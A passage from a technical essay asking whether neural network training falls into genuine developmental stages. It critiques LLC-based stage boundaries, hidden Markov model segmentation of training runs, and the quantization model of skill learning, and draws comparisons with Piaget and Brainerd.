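| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinkage spread to earlier layers |
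| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

The boundary at step 900 has the clearest behavioural evidence. The language model's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies of its training data at about that step. Setting its *positional embedding* (the parameters that encode where each token stands in the text) to zero barely changed the loss before then but noticeably raised it afterwards, so the model had started to use the order of the tokens. It then improved on common sequences of three and four tokens, many of them pieces of words, such as the parts of "Linux" or "Python".

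In the induction circuit, a *previous-token head* in the first layer attends to the token just before the current one and records it. An induction head in the second layer uses those records to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Two first-layer heads began to attend more to the preceding token during LM3, and two second-layer heads became induction heads during LM4. Hoogland and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, and it also improved during LM4. For example, the model became better at completing the name "Dursley" when the name had already appeared in the passage.

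However, the parts of this circuit had begun to connect thousands of steps earlier. Hoogland and colleagues calculated *composition scores* from the weights alone. These scores measure how strongly a second-layer head reads from the directions in which a first-layer head writes. The heads that later became induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, around step 900, but the induction attention pattern only began to form around step 8,500. Their connections with the two previous-token heads lasted, while those with other first-layer heads weakened in later stages.

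Hoogland and colleagues don't discuss Piaget's criteria, but consolidation would require this sort of groundwork in one stage for a later one. It also means that the model starts building induction before step 8,500, when induction becomes visible in the attention patterns. To show that the early connections are groundwork, someone would have to prevent them and see whether the induction heads still formed on time.

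The regression model began by predicting values near zero, which is the best prediction for a model that ignores the examples, because the hidden weights average zero across sequences. During LR2 it learned to use the examples, and nearly all of its improvement took place then.

In LR3 and LR4, the loss hardly fell, but the LLC fell by about 56 in total. Many weights in the network's *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales its internal signals, shrank towards zero. When such a weight is exactly zero, some of the parameters downstream of it can change without affecting the output, which lowers the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the fall. If so, the shrinking weights lowered the LLC, but it is still unclear what made them shrink. The experiment used no explicit penalty on large weights, so some bias towards simplicity in the network or its training may be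 responsible. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have shown that degeneracy was the cause.

The decreases also fit poorly with the theories behind the study, in which simple solutions normally come before complex ones. A lower LLC at the same loss reduces the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian posterior would have preferred the simpler solution from the start, so the theory doesn't explain why training reached it late. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the 2024 version, says the small decrease in LM3 "remains mysterious".

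LM5 deserves more attention than it has received, because it fills 33,000 of the 50,000 steps and the loss fell by 0.34, nearly as much as during LM4, when the induction heads formed. The model must have been learning something, perhaps many small things. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* labels this period "final convergence", which seems premature when the model was still improving this much. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may have missed changes, and they expect only "macroscopic" changes to show up as separate stages in the LLC of a whole network.

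### Their stages are a psychologist's transitions

This study uses "stage" in almost the opposite sense from psychologists, for whom stages are the stable periods. Its stages are the periods in which the LLC rises or falls, and the LLC is stable at the boundaries between them. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* makes the inversion explicit, at least for simple networks, where stages correspond to phase transitions and the "milestones" between them correspond to critical points, at which the loss landscape is level.

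Dividing training at plateaus makes sense in the Bayesian theory, where a plateau in the LLC indicates that the posterior has settled around one solution. Plateaus therefore separate one change of solution from the next. But a psychologist reading the table would call LM1 a transition and look for a stage at step 900. At that point the language model predicts mostly from bigrams and makes little use of position, which describes a way of functioning fairly well.

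Hoogland and colleagues describe the plateaus as brief pauses, and the procedure marks each boundary as a single step with no duration. Periods of change take up almost the whole run. In the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, by contrast, small starting weights produce long plateaus and short bursts of change. Plateaus in the LLC therefore don't establish the alternation of bursts and quiet that Brainerd drew from Piaget's equilibration. Judged by the LLC alone, LM5 comes closest to a long quiet period, but the falling loss counts against that reading.

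The inversion also makes it harder to say what a boundary marks. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* describes a milestone as a point where some structure or behaviour has finished forming. This fits the bigrams at step 900, but not the previous-token heads, which kept strengthening through LM4, or the regression model's weights, which kept shrinking across the boundary at step 126,000.

### How much the boundaries depend on the method

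Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the boundaries: checkpoint spacing, amount of smoothing, time axis (steps or their logarithm), and tolerance. Once a researcher has fixed these, the procedure requires no further judgement.

The signs of the LLC changes in the table suggest which boundaries are most secure. Four of the eight separate a rise from a fall: steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model. The slope must pass through zero at these points on either time axis, because the slope against ln *t* is *t* times the slope against *t*. The other four separate two rises or two falls. The LLC only pauses there, so whether a boundary exists at all can depend on the tolerance and the time axis. The boundary at step 900 is one of these less secure ones, although the behavioural evidence for it is good.

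An artificial example shows how much the axis can matter. Suppose that an LLC curve is the sum of two smooth processes that add equal amounts and approach their limits exponentially, one with a time constant of 100 steps and the other with a time constant of 10,000. Plotted against steps, the curve keeps getting flatter, with no pause. Plotted against the logarithm of steps, its slope peaks near step 100, drops to less than a fifth of that height around step 650, and peaks again near step 10,000. With a large enough tolerance, the procedure would put a boundary in the dip.

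Hoogland and colleagues sensibly use the logarithm because the LLC changes less as training goes on. But the example shows that a pause on a logarithmic axis is not enough to establish that training slowed down and then sped up again, though it doesn't show that any of their four pauses arose this way. Plotting the same four boundaries against ordinary steps would be an easy check.

The repeated runs are more encouraging. Hoogland and colleagues trained five networks in each setting, varying the starting parameters and the order of batches. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and all five regression models went through LR1 to LR5, with very little variation between the regression runs. In three of the five language models, the procedure also subdivided LM5. The researchers draw no conclusions from possible divisions late in training, where the LLC estimates are noisy.

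The agreement between runs makes it unlikely that the main boundaries are accidents of one run. But the procedure's own settings could produce the same boundaries each time, so repeated runs can't show that a different method would find them. The comparison of language models also includes only loss and LLC curves, not the measurements of heads and n-grams used to interpret the stages. Hoogland and colleagues treat the two settings as case studies, since other architectures or data might lead to different development. For instance, they suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the first plateau more prominent, since each bigram would be rarer with a larger vocabulary.

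Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the regression model's total curvature and its curvature in the sharpest direction. Both come from the *Hessian*, the table of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how sharply the landscape curves in each direction. Only one of the four boundaries was visible in these statistics.

They reasonably take this as a weakness of the Hessian, since curvature and degeneracy are different properties. A loss of *aw*² has the same LLC for every positive *a*, but its curvature grows with *a*. A statistic dominated by the sharpest directions could easily miss changes in the flat ones. But the criterion of natural division is whether different measures agree, and here they mostly don't.

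The curvature rose with the LLC in the first part of LR2, then began to fall at around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising. At around step 23,000, the regression model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence, but kept getting better at using the earlier ones. Hoogland and colleagues don't connect these two observations, which may be unrelated. But a researcher who started from the curvature could have put a stage boundary near step 20,000 and then found a change in behaviour to support it.

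A second method, in the 2024 version, agreed somewhat better with the boundaries. The researchers recorded the network's outputs on fixed inputs at each checkpoint, reduced them to a few dimensions, and looked for distinctive turning points in the path. The language model had turning points at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to two of the four boundaries. The regression model had them at steps 2,500, 34,500 and 106,100, which the researchers matched to the first three boundaries, and at step 168,900, in the middle of LR4. Some of these matches are loose. The researchers later moved this work to a separate paper.

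Estimating the LLC away from a minimum is also risky because the sampler can drift downhill and return a negative value. Hoogland and colleagues avoid this by keeping the sampler close to the checkpoint, but say it is an open problem why the estimates work there. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* acknowledges "a slight sleight of hand" on this point.

### Choosing the evidence after the boundaries

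The researchers seem, to some extent, to have chosen their metrics after they knew where the boundaries were. Hoogland and colleagues write that they "search for concomitant changes" to validate the division, and the 2024 version describes a "targeted analysis" that they carried out after identifying the boundaries. This is a reasonable way to explore an unfamiliar process, but someone who knows the boundaries can keep trying metrics until one changes in the right place.

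This danger varies by stage. The measures of in-context learning and induction attention came from earlier research on induction heads, so they were not tailored to LM4. The n-gram score looks more like a measure devised for this study, and according to the 2024 version, other developments might have taken place in LM2.

The stages also cover the entire run, so every change during training falls inside one of them. The model's predictions of common n-grams had to improve at some time, so their improvement between steps 900 and 6,500 is little evidence that LM2 is a real unit. Changes that begin or end at a boundary are better evidence, but they too need a baseline. About a quarter of changes placed at random on a logarithmic axis from step 100 to step 50,000 would land within a factor of 1.25 of one of the language model's four boundaries.

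Finding nothing in LM5 and LR5 is mildly reassuring, because a search loose enough to validate anything would probably have validated those too. Hoogland and colleagues also repeated the early measurements on a one-layer language model, which provides another partial check. Its bigram score, use of position and n-gram scores all changed at step 900, as in the two-layer model, and the LLC had a plateau there. However, the LLC had an earlier plateau at step 400 and then fell until step 900, and they did not closely investigate why. A stricter test would choose the metrics and a rule for dating changes in them before anyone estimated the LLC, then compare the resulting dates with the LLC boundaries and with randomly placed boundaries.

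## The view that stages are cut into continuous change

Segmentation divides training into periods even when change is smooth, so sceptics suspect that the boundaries come from the researcher's method. Brainerd noticed a similar problem with Piaget's criterion of invariant sequence. A psychologist who sets out to record the order of the stages has already assumed that stages exist, which Brainerd said would "smuggle stages into existence before any data are gathered". He therefore thought the criterion had to concern the order of individual behaviours. A researcher who asks a program for five periods of training likewise assumes that the periods exist.

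### Finding five stages in a straight line

Suppose a measurement of a network rises in a straight line throughout training. No point in the run stands out as a boundary between stages. A researcher could still divide the run into K equal periods and describe each by its average, which would replace the line with a staircase.

The staircase fits surprisingly well. A straight line that covers a range R has a variance of R²/12. Within one period it covers only R/K, which leaves a variance of R²/(12K²) around the period's average. The periods therefore explain

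1 − 1/K²

of the variance. Two periods explain 75% of it, three explain 89%, and five explain 96%. Many readers would be impressed by a paper whose five stages accounted for 96% of the variation in a complexity measure, but a straight line gives the same figure.

Researchers who don't want to choose K themselves often use the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, which weighs a model's fit against its number of adjustable quantities:

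BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of measurements, p is the number of adjustable quantities, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. A lower BIC is better, so an extra quantity helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset the ln n it adds.

Suppose there are 154 evenly spaced checkpoints, and random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the line's range. A staircase with K steps has 2K adjustable quantities, namely K heights, K − 1 boundaries and the size of the noise. A sloping line has only three (height, slope and noise). These are roughly the results to expect:

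| Model | Share of the line's variance explained | BIC, relative to the sloping line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 75% | +349 |
| 3 steps | 89% | +254 |
| 5 steps | 96% | +166 |
| 7 steps | 98% | +135 |
| 9 steps | 98.8% | +129 |
| 12 steps | 99.3% | +138 |
| Sloping line | 100% | 0 |

The sloping line has a BIC at least 129 lower than that of any staircase, and statisticians usually treat a difference of 10 as very strong evidence. Among the staircases, the one with nine steps has the lowest BIC. A researcher who compared only staircases would therefore report nine stages and could truthfully say that they had used a standard criterion to choose the number. The criterion works properly here as long as the line is among the candidates.

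Better data make the problem worse by adding steps to the best staircase. It has about 20 steps if the noise falls to 1% of the range, and about 19 with the original noise and ten times as many checkpoints. If the run consisted of five flat stages with independent noise, more data would strengthen the evidence for five. A stage count that keeps rising as the measurements improve therefore suggests a slope.

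An even simpler check is to subtract the staircase from the data and plot what remains. Only noise remains if the stages are flat, but a straight line leaves a sawtooth. With five steps, the sawtooth climbs in each period from 10% of the range below that period's average to 10% above it, then starts again.

### Breaks in a random walk

Real measurements of a network rarely follow a straight line. But training changes the parameters in small steps, so a statistic computed from them is usually close to its value at the previous checkpoint. A *random walk*, which moves up or down at random from its current value at each step, has the same property without any trend.

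Econometricians have studied how such series mislead people who look for breaks in them. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, found that a standard way of estimating the date of a break can place one near the middle of a series that has none, if the series accumulates its random changes as a random walk does. Bai (1998), in *A Note on Spurious Break*, proved this mathematically. Letting the BIC choose the number of breaks doesn't solve the problem. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, showed that it finds far too many in series of this kind. They suggest that the BIC can serve as a proxy for what people infer from looking at a graph. If so, inspecting the curve by eye is no safer.

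Simple arithmetic explains why this happens. Dividing a long random walk into K equal periods, each with its own average, leaves 1/K of the expected variance, so five periods remove 80% of it. With independent noise at 154 checkpoints, the same five periods would remove less than 3%. The best place for a single boundary is also the middle, where it leaves half of the expected variance, compared with 82% for a boundary a tenth of the way through.

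These results show that a method which assumes independent noise around fixed levels can find many convincing breaks in a series that only drifts at random. Training is not a random walk, because the loss gives it a direction, so we can't infer from these results how often segmentations of training runs go wrong.

### Segmenting a run with a hidden Markov model

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed the most widely applicable way of segmenting training with many measurements at once. They use a *hidden Markov model* (HMM), which assumes the system is always in one of a fixed number of unseen states. Each state has its own typical values for the measurements, and the measurements scatter around them. The chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. If a state has a 3% chance of ending at each checkpoint, it lasts about 33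 checkpoints on average.

A program fits the model by adjusting the typical values, the amount of scatter and the chances of switching to make the recorded measurements as probable as it can. It then assigns each checkpoint to a state, and a boundary falls wherever the state changes. Hu and colleagues draw the result as a *training map*, a diagram of the states with arrows for the moves between them.

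They computed 14 statistics at each checkpoint, including the average size of the weights, their variance, and the average singular value of the weight matrices. All of these describe the parameters, so the segmentation uses no information about behaviour. They standardised each statistic over a run by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This puts all 14 on a common scale without removing any trend.

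Each state in an HMM has fixed typical values, so the model represents a steady rise most simply as a series of steps. Hu and colleagues chose a model with discrete states because earlier research had suggested that learning can pass through a few distinct states, and they list this assumption among the limitations of their method. In their discussion, they say the results show that a discrete, low-dimensional representation of training exists. This is true, but a straight line can also be given a discrete, low-dimensional representation.

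Their image-recognition experiments are close to a real example of the straight line. They trained a network 40 times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and describe its learning as smooth and insensitive to the random seed. The state changes resembled one another, and the overall size of the weights rose at every one. The HMM still had five states. For a smaller network that learned to read handwritten digits, the changes were similarly uniform, and the HMM had six states.

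The number of states also depended heavily on the method. For the CIFAR-100 runs, Hu and colleagues used the BIC to choose the number of states in three models. The HMM with all 14 statistics had 5 states, and an HMM with only one of them had 10. A clustering method that ignores the order of the checkpoints had 16, the most they allowed, and it reached that limit in five of their six experiments. They preferred fewer states because they make a model easier to interpret. That is a sensible reason for choosing a summary, but it is the same kind of reason as economy and elegance, which led Brainerd to call descriptive stages arbitrary.

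### Five states in fifty language models

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method to language models on a much larger scale. They used five sizes, between 14 million and 410 million parameters, of Pythia, a family of openly available models trained on the Pile. They trained each size with nine new seeds, which changed both the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches. With the five original runs, this gives 50 runs of 143,000 steps. Each run has 154 checkpoints, 11 before step 1,000 and the rest 1,000 steps apart.

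Van der Wal and colleagues gave the HMM five states at every size so that they could compare sizes, and they report that five was close to the best number by the BIC. The table below compares the average boundaries with the ones you would get by keeping the first boundary and dividing the rest of the run into four equal periods. The paper doesn't make this comparison, which is simple arithmetic on its published figures.

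| Model size | Published boundaries (thousands of steps) | Equal division after the first boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5, 38, 72, 108 | 39.5, 74.0, 108.5 |
| 31M | 7, 42, 69, 104 | 41.0, 75.0, 109.0 |
| 70M | 6, 28, 58, 94 | 40.3, 74.5, 108.8 |
| 160M | 2, 18, 61, 100 | 37.3, 72.5, 107.8 |
| 410M | 18, 35, 73, 114 | 49.3, 80.5, 111.8 |

For the 14M model, every boundary after an early change is within 2,000 steps of where equal division would put it, which is less than the variation between seeds. The HMM therefore seems to have cut the rest of the run into quarters, as it might if the change were steady. Equal division roughly fits the 31M model but doesn't fit the 70M or 160M models. The comparison is not very informative for the 410M model, because its first three boundaries vary between seeds by more than 20,000 steps, even without the two least stable runs.

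A sceptic could try to explain the misfits, but each explanation makes the sceptic's hypothesis more flexible. The 70M model's periods last 6,000, 22,000, 30,000, 36,000 and 49,000 steps, and a smooth curve that gradually flattens would also produce increasingly long periods. In the 160M model, equal division starting from the second boundary instead of the first predicts boundaries at 59,700 and 101,300 steps, close to the published 61,000 and 100,000. If any smooth curve and any starting point are allowed, almost no set of boundaries could count against the hypothesis.

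The sceptical reading also depends on how van der Wal and colleagues prepared their data. They write that they standardised the statistics "across seeds" for each checkpoint within each model size. Taken literally, this means they subtracted the average of the ten runs at each checkpoint, which would remove any trend the runs shared. There would then be no shared trend to divide into stages, and the nearly equal periods of the 14M model would need another explanation.

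The literal interpretation is hard to reconcile with their results, however, because the runs of the 14M model all change state at about the same steps. If the ten runs averaged zero on every statistic at every checkpoint, consecutive states that all the runs occupied at the same time would have the same average values, and the HMM could tell them apart only by how the statistics varied together. It seems more likely that van der Wal and colleagues standardised all the checkpoints of a given model size together, which would have kept the trend, but this would need to be checked against their code.

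As with the LLC boundaries, the agreement between seeds could come from the method, because the method would cut ten similar smooth curves in the same places.

The two middle boundaries are between steps 1,000 and 10,000 in the published text but between steps 18,000 and 73,000 in the table. If the table is right, three of the four boundaries fall after step 10,000, when most of the linguistic measures had nearly levelled off. The spacing of the checkpoints may partly explain why these boundaries fall so late. An HMM fitted to a list of checkpoints ignores the number of steps between them, so the first 1,000 steps provide only 7% of its data, however much the network learns in them.

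### Evidence that the states carry information

Defenders of HMM segmentation can reply that its states correspond to information the method was not given. Two of the 410M runs (seeds 3 and 4) had sudden rises in loss and large drops in accuracy. Of all 50 runs, only these two returned to an earlier state. Long before their accuracy fell behind, both had also entered one state too early and missed the normal transition to the next.

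Van der Wal and colleagues then tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. For the 410M model, these counts explained 99% of the variance between runs. That is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only ten runs and the two unstable ones account for much of the variance. The five counts always add up to 154, so only four are independent, and four predictors unrelated to accuracy would explain 44% of the variance among ten runs on average. For the other model sizes, the counts explained between 3% and 75% of the variance.

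HMMs fitted to the 31M, 70M and 160M models also explained at least 96% of the variance among the 410M runs, though the one fitted to the 14M model explained only 18%. This suggests that the unstable runs are unusual in a way that doesn't depend on one particular fit. Reliable prediction of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so the HMMs don't yet provide a practical early warning.

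So the method can detect a real disturbance, since something sudden did happen to the two unstable runs, but this doesn't show that its boundaries in the stable runs are real. A measure of how far each run strayed from the others might also have identified the unstable runs, without using states.

Hu and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. Such a network can memorise its training examples long before it gets new ones right, a delay called *grokking*. Some of the 40 runs took thousands more passes through the data than others, and the HMM gave them different paths. The time spent in each state explained 98% of the variance in how long the runs took to reach 90% accuracy on new examples. Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour state* if only some runs visit it and it is associated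 with slower learning.

They also changed the training set-up to see whether the map would change. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches made the network learn about 30 times faster, and all its runs now followed a single path. Removing two stabilising features from the CIFAR-100 network had the opposite effect, and its runs now split between a path that reached the target accuracy in about 3,500 steps and one that took about 7,300.

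In the ordinary image networks, where every run took the same path, time in the states explained only 9% and 5% of the variance. This is a good reason to trust the forks more than the divisions along a single path. Even a fork may be a cut through a continuous range. On the fast path in the addition task, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations, while the slower paths began with a fall of either 0.59 or 2.08. The runs might lie along a continuum, with the best results in the middle.

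### Recovering changes in the data

A more direct test would change the data at known times and check whether an HMM could find those times from the weights. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, took a step toward this test with two collections of text whose content changed over the years: Reddit posts with images, sorted into true content and five kinds of misinformation, and Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. The changes happened naturally, so there was no list of true dates to check the HMM's results against.

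Guan divided the Reddit data into 35 periods of 60 days and the Yelp data into 56 periods of 90 days. For each period he trained new networks with ten seeds, then reduced their weights to three numbers, which kept about 11% of the variance. He fitted a hidden Markov model that could only move forward through its states, with 11 states for Reddit and 15 for Yelp, or one for every three or four periods. His design is more like a cross-sectional study in psychology, which tests different children at each age, than like segmenting the training of a single network.

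The states matched how common each label was, which Guan could measure without looking at the weights. In the Reddit data, the difference in label frequencies averaged 0.012 between periods in the same state and 0.105 between periods in different states, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.7 or 1 (completely different), depending on the units. Brainerd asked for this sort of independent measurement. If the mix of labels shifts and the weights of networks trained on it shift too, the mix is a plausible cause.

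Guan also tested each network on data from every other period. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, networks scored higher on periods in their own state than on periods in other states, by 0.109 for Reddit and 0.018 for Yelp. Dividing the same periods into equal blocks instead of HMM states gave almost the same advantages, 0.104 and 0.017.

The HMM was significantly better than equal blocks, but the blocks reproduced 95% of its advantage for Reddit and 91% for Yelp. Guan suggests that a few large shifts dominate each collection and that any division into consecutive blocks would detect them. A sceptic would say that any such division would show an advantage whenever data drift gradually, because nearby periods resemble each other.

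To control for nearness in time, Guan compared pairs of periods that were equally far apart. Pairs in the same state still had an advantage of 0.027 for Reddit and 0.006 for Yelp. Steady drift therefore can't be the whole explanation, but smooth drift that is faster in some years than in others could be. An HMM would tend to put more boundaries in the fast years, so among pairs equally far apart, those with less change between them would be more likely to share a state.

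### Checks that could distinguish the two views

None of this shows that training is continuous. It shows that a segmentation alone can't decide the matter. Four further checks could help:

| Check | Result expected from continuous change | Result expected from stages |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the segmentation with a smooth model | A simple line or curve fits better than any staircase, after allowing for the number of adjustable quantities | The staircase fits better |
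| Segment simulated smooth data | The simulated runs yield about as many periods, which fit about as well | The real run's periods fit clearly better |
| Compare different methods | Boundaries agree no more often than equal or random division would predict | Boundaries agree more often, including at unequal intervals |
| Predict behaviour not used in the segmentation | Knowing the period adds nothing once the training step is known | Knowing the period improves the prediction |

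A model of smooth change is the easiest comparison to add. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Guan compared their HMM with one, since their alternatives all divide the data into groups or blocks. Hu and colleagues mention a promising candidate, the autoregressive HMM, for future work. In that model, each state can have its own rule for how the measurements change from one checkpoint to the next. One state is then enough to describe a steady slope, and a new state is useful only if that rule changes.

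However, a continuous model is a fair rival to a stage model only if there is some limit on how quickly its rate of change can vary. The S-shaped learning curves of Saxe and colleagues' linear networks are smooth, but with small starting weights they look like steps. A continuous model that could bend this sharply anywhere would fit stages as well as gradual change, so beating it would prove very little.

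Simulation could test whether gradual trends and random drift are enough to produce apparent stages. A researcher could fit a gradual trend to each statistic, add noise that persists between checkpoints as much as the real noise does, and generate many artificial runs. The researcher would then segment each one, repeating every choice made for the real data, including the choice of the number of states. If these runs usually produced five convincing states, finding five in a real run would be weak evidence for stages.

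Agreement between methods is good evidence only if the methods could have disagreed. Any two reasonable programs that fit five flat steps to a straight line will put the boundaries in the same places. A comparison between HMM states and plateaus in the LLC would be more informative, because the HMM uses statistics of the weights and the LLC uses the loss around them. Researchers would have to fix the settings beforehand, since the LLC boundaries depend on choices such as smoothing and the time axis.

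For the last check, a researcher could fix the boundaries, choose new tests of behaviour, and see whether scores change more at the boundaries than a smooth function of the training step predicts. Guan's tests on other periods come closest to this, but they use time between periods instead of training steps. The scores should be continuous, such as the probability of the right answer, because a pass mark can make gradual improvement look sudden. The PolyPythias checkpoints are public, so anyone could try this at the 14M model's boundaries near steps 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, where there is most reason to suspect that training was simply divided into equal parts.

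## The view that training is many small transitions

On a third view, the sudden changes are real, but each one belongs to a particular skill, such as carrying a digit in addition, and helps only with examples that need that skill. Because different skills arrive at different times, a run has many transitions and few or no general stages. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, repeat a speculation by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and his colleagues that "phase transitions are everywhere".

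Supporters of this view don't discuss developmental psychology, but the pattern they describe resembles an extreme form of horizontal décalage, as if a child grasped each kind of conservation overnight, a year after the previous one. Each change would be abrupt, but the changes wouldn't happen at the same time, so they would fail the criterion of concurrence.

### A smooth curve made of steps

Suppose that a network learns a long series of skills, and each lowers the overall loss by the same amount. The loss on each skill falls along an S-shaped curve, and the middle 80% of the fall takes 1,000 steps. The shape of the overall loss curve then depends on how far apart the skills are:

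| Steps between one skill and the next | Steepest slope of the overall loss, compared with its shallowest | Appearance of the overall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.4 times as steep | Staircase |
| 1,000 | 1.5 times as steep | Slope with ripples |
| 500 | 1.01 times as steep | Straight line |

In the last case, only about two skills are in the middle of their fall at any moment, but the overall curve shows no boundary. The curve would also be a straight line if every skill improved steadily throughout the run, so we can't tell from it which of the two happened.

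A real network would not learn skills at equal intervals. If it learns them at random times, averaging ten per 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of the slope is 27% of its average. A segmentation might then put a boundary where several unrelated skills happen to cluster. If the data largely determine when the network learns each skill, the same cluster would even recur with other seeds. With 1,000 skills per 1,000 steps, the standard deviation falls below 3% of the average.

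In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) produced this effect by training a network on 64 *parity* tasks, some more frequent than others. In each task, the network had to classify the number of ones among certain bits as odd or even. The loss on each task fell sharply at its own time. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task.

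### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed the best-known version of this idea. They wanted to explain why loss falls so regularly as networks and datasets grow, roughly as a *power law* (in proportion to a fixed power of the size). They made three assumptions:

- Prediction depends on many discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. A network has either learned a quantum or not.
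- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequency with which examples need the *k*-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

If every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, the avoidable loss remaining after *n* quanta is proportional to the total frequency of the quanta not yet learned. That total falls smoothly, roughly in proportion to n^−α. For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. If this account is right, halving the avoidable loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta, so learning a single late quantum would not visibly change the overall loss curve.

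They tested the quantization model on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss declined smoothly. They had expected learning time to be inversely proportional to frequency, but a task ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn. The average loss therefore fell faster with training steps than they had predicted. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

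The parity tasks show that the mechanism can work, but Michaud and colleagues built the separate skills into the data. A related model, which *Position* (2025) summarises, also starts with predefined skills. Each skill grows along a sigmoid curve, with the most frequent skills growing first, much like the modes in Saxe's linear networks. The same kind of learning can therefore produce visible plateaus when there are a few well-separated modes and a smooth curve when there are many.

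The pattern was less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but for most it fell at several. They call the first kind of token *monogenic*, because its loss would depend on one quantum, and the second *polygenic*. These comparisons are between finished models, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens during training.

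The distinction also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a sharp curve counts as one quantum and a gradual curve counts as several. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run at each size.

### Later tests of the model

Another objection, from *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), is that the quantization model typically treats skills as independent and adds up their effects. Minniti and colleagues studied a case where skills combine. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which needed its own parity and one shared with other tasks. On the task they highlight, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own parity, and fell again when it learned the shared one.

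A task with dozens of components could therefore improve gradually even if the network learned every component suddenly. If the same missing component were holding back enough tasks, they would all improve together when the network learned it, which would look much like a general stage. Minniti and colleagues have not tested their account on natural language, and they say it is unclear how far it applies to complex skills that may develop gradually.

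Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, ran the largest test on real text. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted a sigmoid to the loss on each token in a validation set:

loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is the standard S-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1. The *learning time* τ is the midpoint of the fall, Δ is its size, and λ is its sharpness.

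The learning times varied widely, with many early in training and progressively fewer later. Wang and colleagues then modeled every token's loss as falling in the same way, differing only in when it fell. This closely reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. Learning times also rose steadily with the amount of context needed to predict a token, from short phrases to more than 256 tokens. This steady rise makes it hard to separate a period of short n-grams from a period of longer ones.

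This is good evidence that the network learns different tokens at different times, but weaker evidence that it learns each one suddenly. Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to every token but report no formal comparison with a more gradual curve. With a small λ, a sigmoid is nearly a straight line over a training run, and a sum of enough sigmoids can match almost any smooth curve. They released the loss curves of a million tokens, so others could make the comparison.

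They also used the learning times to change the training data. In one experiment, they favoured text with many tokens due to be learned in the next 1,800 steps, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. In another, on arithmetic problems, adding examples with learning times near the current step helped most. Learning times therefore partly indicate what a network is ready to learn. But a network that learned gradually, starting with the easier examples, might benefit in the same way.

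Other researchers accept that networks learn separate skills but doubt that they learn all of them abruptly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for quanta from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) matches sharp drops in a small transformer's loss to particular skills, such as copying a fact from earlier in the sequence, but reports that later mechanisms emerged more gradually.

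### How POLCA looks for hidden transitions

If predicting a token depends on several skills, its loss curve may blur several sudden improvements together. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation) to separate them by dividing each change in a token's loss among directions of movement in parameter space.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first choose the directions. A network may have millions of parameters, but most of its movement during training lies in a much smaller subspace. At regular checkpoints, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding those already chosen. They later discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run, since such a direction probably reflects oscillation.

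POLCA then splits the change in each example's loss from one checkpoint to the next among the directions. For each direction, it multiplies the slope of the example's loss along that direction by the distance the parameters moved along it. If the slope is −3 and the parameters moved 0.2, the loss fell by 0.6 along that direction. For another example with a slope of +1, the same movement raised the loss by 0.2. After a small correction for curvature, POLCA adds up these changes over training to get the example's *projected loss* along that direction.

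Finally, a clustering program groups the examples whose projected losses follow similar curves. It handles each direction separately, so one example can belong to several groups, and it leaves out examples that fit none. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also remove the examples whose projected loss rises, on average about half of all examples.

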